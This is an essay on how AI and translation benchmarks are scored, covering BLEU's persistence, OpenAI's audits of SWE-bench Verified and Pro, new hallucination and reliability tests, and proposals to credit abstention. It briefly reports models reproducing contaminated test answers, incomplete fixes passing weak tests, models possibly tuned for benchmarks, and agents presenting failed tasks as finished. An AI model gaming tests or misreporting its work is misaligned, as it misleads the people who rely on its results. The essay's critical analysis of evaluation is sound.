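In 2018 Matt Post released SacreBLEU, a tool that standardises how BLEU is calculated. It made scores comparable across papers while letting researchers keep using BLEU, and it was slowly gaining users by 2020. Even so, 38 of the 218 papers from 2019 and 2020 had all four faults that Marie and colleagues looked for: they used BLEU alone, ran no significance test, copied scores from elsewhere without SacreBLEU, and compared systems trained or tested on different data.

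Reviewers sometimes defended the old measure, BLEU. One reviewer for a 2017 conference was "rather suspicious" that a paper reported results for METEOR, a rival metric, but not for BLEU. Marie and colleagues write that some reviewers even ask authors to remove other metrics, but they don't say how common this is. Even so, this evidence is more direct than the evidence on abstention, where it is only an inference that reviewers would punish a loss of accuracy.

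### Learned metrics and the companies behind them

The most prominent newer metrics are trained on human ratings. COMET uses a neural network that takes the original sentence, the system's translation and the reference, and predicts how highly a person would rate the translation. It can therefore give a high score to a good translation whose wording differs from the reference. Ricardo Rei and three colleagues introduced COMET in 2020, and others have since built on it. *COMET-poly* (2025), for example, also uses other candidate translations when scoring a translation.

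Companies have been closely involved in developing alternatives to BLEU. The translation company Unbabel and the Lisbon university IST entered a metric called COMET-22 in WMT's 2022 metrics task, and Google Translate entered its own metric in 2025 (*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, 2025). A translation company has a practical reason to want an accurate metric because it has to decide whether a new system is good enough to release, whereas an academic author who picks the wrong system because of BLEU may never find out. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), a large evaluation of automatic metrics, takes its title from the release decision.

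The learned metrics spread slowly in published research. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) counted the metrics in 345 papers it describes as recent. BLEU appeared in 341 of them, or 98.8%, the same share as in the earlier survey. COMET, the most common neural metric, appeared in only 36, or 10.4%. The search for papers used "BLEU" as one of its title terms, which may have inflated BLEU's share a little but can hardly explain a gap this large. COMET's share may have risen since 2024.

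People will evidently trust a familiar score even if it isn't well defined. Researchers can calculate BLEU over a whole test set at once or average it over sentences, but only ten of those 341 papers stated which method they had used.

COMET is an imperfect replacement for BLEU. According to the title of a study cited in *COMET-poly*, metrics trained this way struggle in unfamiliar domains, and *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) covers the problems of using it. BLEU's flaws are well known, and anyone can inspect its calculation. Researchers who switch to COMET have to trust a neural network and learn a new set of flaws.

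Machine translation challenges the view that better metrics will matter once an influential operator adopts them. WMT was the field's central competition, and in 2020 its organisers had human judges rank the systems. Adding a second metric to a paper was also easy, since scoring an existing translation again takes no new test and very little work. Yet most authors kept BLEU as their main result, probably because they cared most about comparing their systems with the results table in the last paper on the same dataset, which used BLEU. For today's language models, the equivalent is the table of results a rival publishes with a new model, which a change to one leaderboard may not affect.

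### How OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

A measure can lose its place much faster when a few large companies set the convention. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems selected from 1,699 SWE-bench problems that software engineers had reviewed. It became a standard entry in model release tables. On 19 February 2026, the operators of SWE-bench's official leaderboard had just run the benchmark again on current models, and Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, called SWE-bench one of the benchmarks that laboratories "love to list".

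Four days later OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons, meaning that models had seen test material during training. Every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

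The other reason is faulty tests. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, most often tests that required details missing from the problem description. In one case the tests checked for a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

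About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, were faulty. A model that solved all the others would score about 83.6%, only a little above the best score at the time. The remaining differences between leading models' scores were weak evidence of differences in skill.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. Models had gone from solving 23.3% of its 731 public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If that estimate is right, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, because only about 70% of the tasks are sound.

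OpenAI could change its own headline test in a day, but other organisations made their own decisions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still gives results on 484 of its tasks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) set up SWE-bench Pro for its own dashboard, possibly for reasons unrelated to OpenAI's advice. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that CAIS checked its method by reproducing OpenAI's published result for GPT-5.4. SWE-bench is missing from the first seven rows of Google DeepMind's table for Gemini 4, though Google may also have had its own reasons.

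Moving away from SWE-bench Verified was easier than replacing BLEU. OpenAI's criticism of the benchmark carried unusual weight because OpenAI had created it. The benchmark had also stopped being useful to laboratories because it could no longer separate their models. Binary grading, by contrast, still separates models on a new, hard test, so laboratories can keep using it however many benchmarks they discard.

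### Faulty tasks and error penalties

Neither audit proposed any credit for abstaining, so an agent that admits it has no reliable fix would still score zero. OpenAI moved from one benchmark with binary grading to another, although its own researchers had suggested adding confidence targets to SWE-bench the year before. The second audit concludes that a good test should be hard to game, be easy to trust and accurately reflect capability or alignment.

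One of the faults in SWE-bench Pro made guessing more rewarding. Some tasks had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. This was the human reviewers' most common label for 9.4% of the tasks, while OpenAI's partly automated review found the fault in 4.1%. Repairing those tests would remove some of the reward for submitting doubtful work, even with binary grading.

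Faulty benchmark problems also need repair before anyone can introduce an error penalty. A perfect programmer who submitted a correct fix for all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified would still fail the 82 faulty ones, so an error penalty would deduct points for correct fixes.

| Error penalty | Score on the 418 sound problems | Deduction for the 82 faulty ones | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
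| 0 | 83.6 | 0 | 83.6 |
| 1 | 83.6 | 16.4 | 67.2 |
| 3 | 83.6 | 49.2 | 34.4 |

This programmer loses one point on a faulty problem under binary grading, but four with a penalty of 3. A laboratory whose model lost that many points for correct work would have good reason to reject the new scoring. The audits therefore matter for abstention, because they produce the clean tasks that a penalty requires.

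### Three new tests of reliability

Most people who want to measure reliability have built new benchmarks rather than rescoring old ones. Three tests from 2026 measure it in very different ways.

| Test | What it measures | What happens when a model declines |
|---|---|---|
| *HalluHard* | Share of checkable claims that the cited source doesn't support | Claims it leaves out don't count |
| Full Fact's trust benchmark | Chatbots' answers to 22 questions, judged on five criteria | Communicating uncertainty is part of one criterion |
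| Humanity's First Exam | Share of easy questions that a model gets right every time | It earns nothing |

#### HalluHard

*HalluHard* (February 2026) starts conversations with 950 questions on law, research, medicine and programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The tested model has to cite sources, and an automatic judge opens them to check whether each one exists and supports the claim. On research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of missing or wrong references from 38.6% to 7.0% and its rate of unsupported claims from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2-thinking improved about as much on references, but 51.6% of its claims still lacked support.

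Outside the programming section, the hallucination rate is the number of unsupported claims divided by the number of checkable claims. A model therefore improves its rate by leaving out any claim that is more likely to be false than its average claim. A model with a rate of 60% gains by dropping any claim it is less than 40% sure of, and for a model with a rate of 30% the threshold is 70%. This rewards caution, but a model could also get an excellent rate by making only a few safe claims. The researchers sample up to five claims from each answer to keep models comparable, but this doesn't prevent that strategy. In the programming section, the judge marks whole responses, so a model that refused every request would have a rate of zero.

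A separate experiment with 350 short questions tested abstention directly. Models tended to decline questions about artworks and papers that the researchers had invented, but were more likely to hallucinate about obscure real ones. The researchers suggest that obscure real items leave some trace in the training data, so a guess has a chance of being right, and they cite Kalai and colleagues on why a model would then guess. The pattern fits that explanation, although the experiment didn't vary the scoring.

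The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that two Chinese open models, Kimi-K2-thinking and GLM-4.7-thinking, did badly on the new benchmark despite competing well on others. The article suggests that their developers may have optimised them for benchmark scores. The models may also know less about the subjects tested.

*HalluWorld* (2026), another hallucination test, followed within three months. It compares models' claims with a reference world, such as a grid, whose true state the tester knows. On its 12 hardest grid settings, OpenAI's old o3 had the lowest average hallucination rate, at 15.5%, compared with 17.1% for the much newer GPT-5.5. On *HalluHard*, OpenAI's newer models generally did better than its older ones. Laboratories could therefore choose whichever test gave the more flattering result, and they would not know which to pick if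 they wanted a single target for training.

#### Full Fact's trust benchmark

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity that writes for the public and policymakers, put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* lists five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limits.

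Many answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom where the four nations' rules differ. A binary grader might accept such an answer if it matched the rule in England, whereas a fact-checker can see that the missing caveat would mislead someone in Scotland. The method uses only 22 questions and manual marking, so it is too small and slow to guide model training, but Full Fact plans further reports over the next year.

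#### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026. It contains 544 elementary prompts, some with images, covering 20 basic capabilities. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says the exam is meant to test whether a model can solve an easy task, and slight variations of it, every time.

*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with consistently right answers on 92.4% of question families. The top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100% when they needed only one right answer in several tries. LSDI's *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) cautions that a test promoted by Google DeepMind isn't an independent evaluation. However, Google's best model came third, so the test doesn't obviously favour its maker.

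The rule makes lucky guesses nearly worthless without deducting any points. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, but four independent guesses are all right only 0.4% of the time. However, the rule gives no credit for abstaining, so a model that answers "I don't know" scores the same as one that confidently states the same falsehood every time.

#### Will developers adopt them?

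*HalluHard* has had the most time to attract developers, but it isn't among the prominent rows of the Gemini 4 table. Humanity's First Exam has a better chance of adoption, since a large laboratory supports it and a rival can advertise ranking first on it. If developers adopt it, their models should become steadier on easy questions, but their release tables would still give them no reason to make a model abstain on hard ones.

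### Rescoring a benchmark that people already use

An established benchmark could start rewarding caution in its next version, as SQuAD did in 2018, but recent revisions have mostly changed the questions. SWE-bench Verified and SimpleQA Verified removed bad items. Humanity's Last Exam now has a version, HLE-Rolling, that receives corrections and new questions.

Epoch AI's instruction to guess on SimpleQA Verified comes closest to an open rubric, because it in effect means that wrong answers carry no penalty. Kalai and colleagues showed with SimpleQA that announcing a full scoring rule is technically simple, so an operator could do the same without writing new questions.

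Humanity's Last Exam could change its ranking more easily than most benchmarks because its operators already ask every model for its confidence. On the *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* page, Scale AI states that current models show "uncalibrated overconfidence". But the leaderboard ranks models by accuracy, with ties when the differences are within the margin of error.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
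|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% |

Gemini's accuracy is two points higher than GPT-5.4 Pro's, but its calibration error is 13 points higher too. That error is no lower than GPT-5's 50%, although Gemini is almost twice as accurate as GPT-5. Publishing calibration error has not been enough to make every developer reduce it.

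The operators could replace the two numbers with one by scoring each answer with the calibration reward that Damani and colleagues used in training. The operators have the stated confidence for each answer, so they could recalculate the old results without rerunning any models. The new ranking would at first apply a rule that the models weren't given when they were tested, but developers could prepare for it before the next round.

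The experience with BLEU suggests that leaderboard operators should also stop making plain accuracy the headline score. If it stays as prominent as its replacement, developers can keep quoting whichever score their rivals quote.

### What reviewers and buyers can require

Marie and colleagues didn't expect better metrics to win on merit alone, so they wrote a guideline for authors and a checklist for reviewers. A paper earns one point for each of four things:

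- It uses a metric that agrees with human judgment better than BLEU does, or a human evaluation.
- It tests whether differences are statistically significant.
- It calculates its own scores, or makes sure that copied ones are comparable.
- It compares systems that used the same data.

The average paper's score fell over the decade. Marie and colleagues say the guideline will help only if authors adopt it and reviewers check that they have. The 2024 count shows little sign that the guideline changed which metrics people reported, though some of those papers may have been written too early to follow it.

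None of the four points deals with abstention or calibration, since a translation system normally has to translate whatever it receives. A similar checklist for language models could ask whether a paper reports the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each test. A reviewer could check this in a minute, and reporting all three would stop authors from hiding a rise in errors behind a small gain in accuracy. For software agents, the checklist could ask for the share of failed tasks that the agent presented as finished.

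Such a rule has to specify which figures papers must report. A second column like the one for Humanity's Last Exam would satisfy a general request to "report calibration", but developers can leave that column out of their announcements. The rule also has to bar reviewers from rejecting a paper merely because accuracy fell, or authors will keep avoiding methods that lose a few right answers but prevent many more wrong ones.

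Buyers can apply more direct pressure by refusing to pay. A hospital or government department could ask suppliers to test a model on the kinds of questions it handles, with a penalty that reflects how serious a mistake would be there. It wouldn't have to wait for a public leaderboard to choose the right threshold. Full Fact wants independent organisations to check companies' promises, and it cites Microsoft AI's chief executive as saying that there is now broad agreement on outside auditors. An auditor with access to a company's systems could collect the same three shares for every model, including those the company would rather leave out of its release table.
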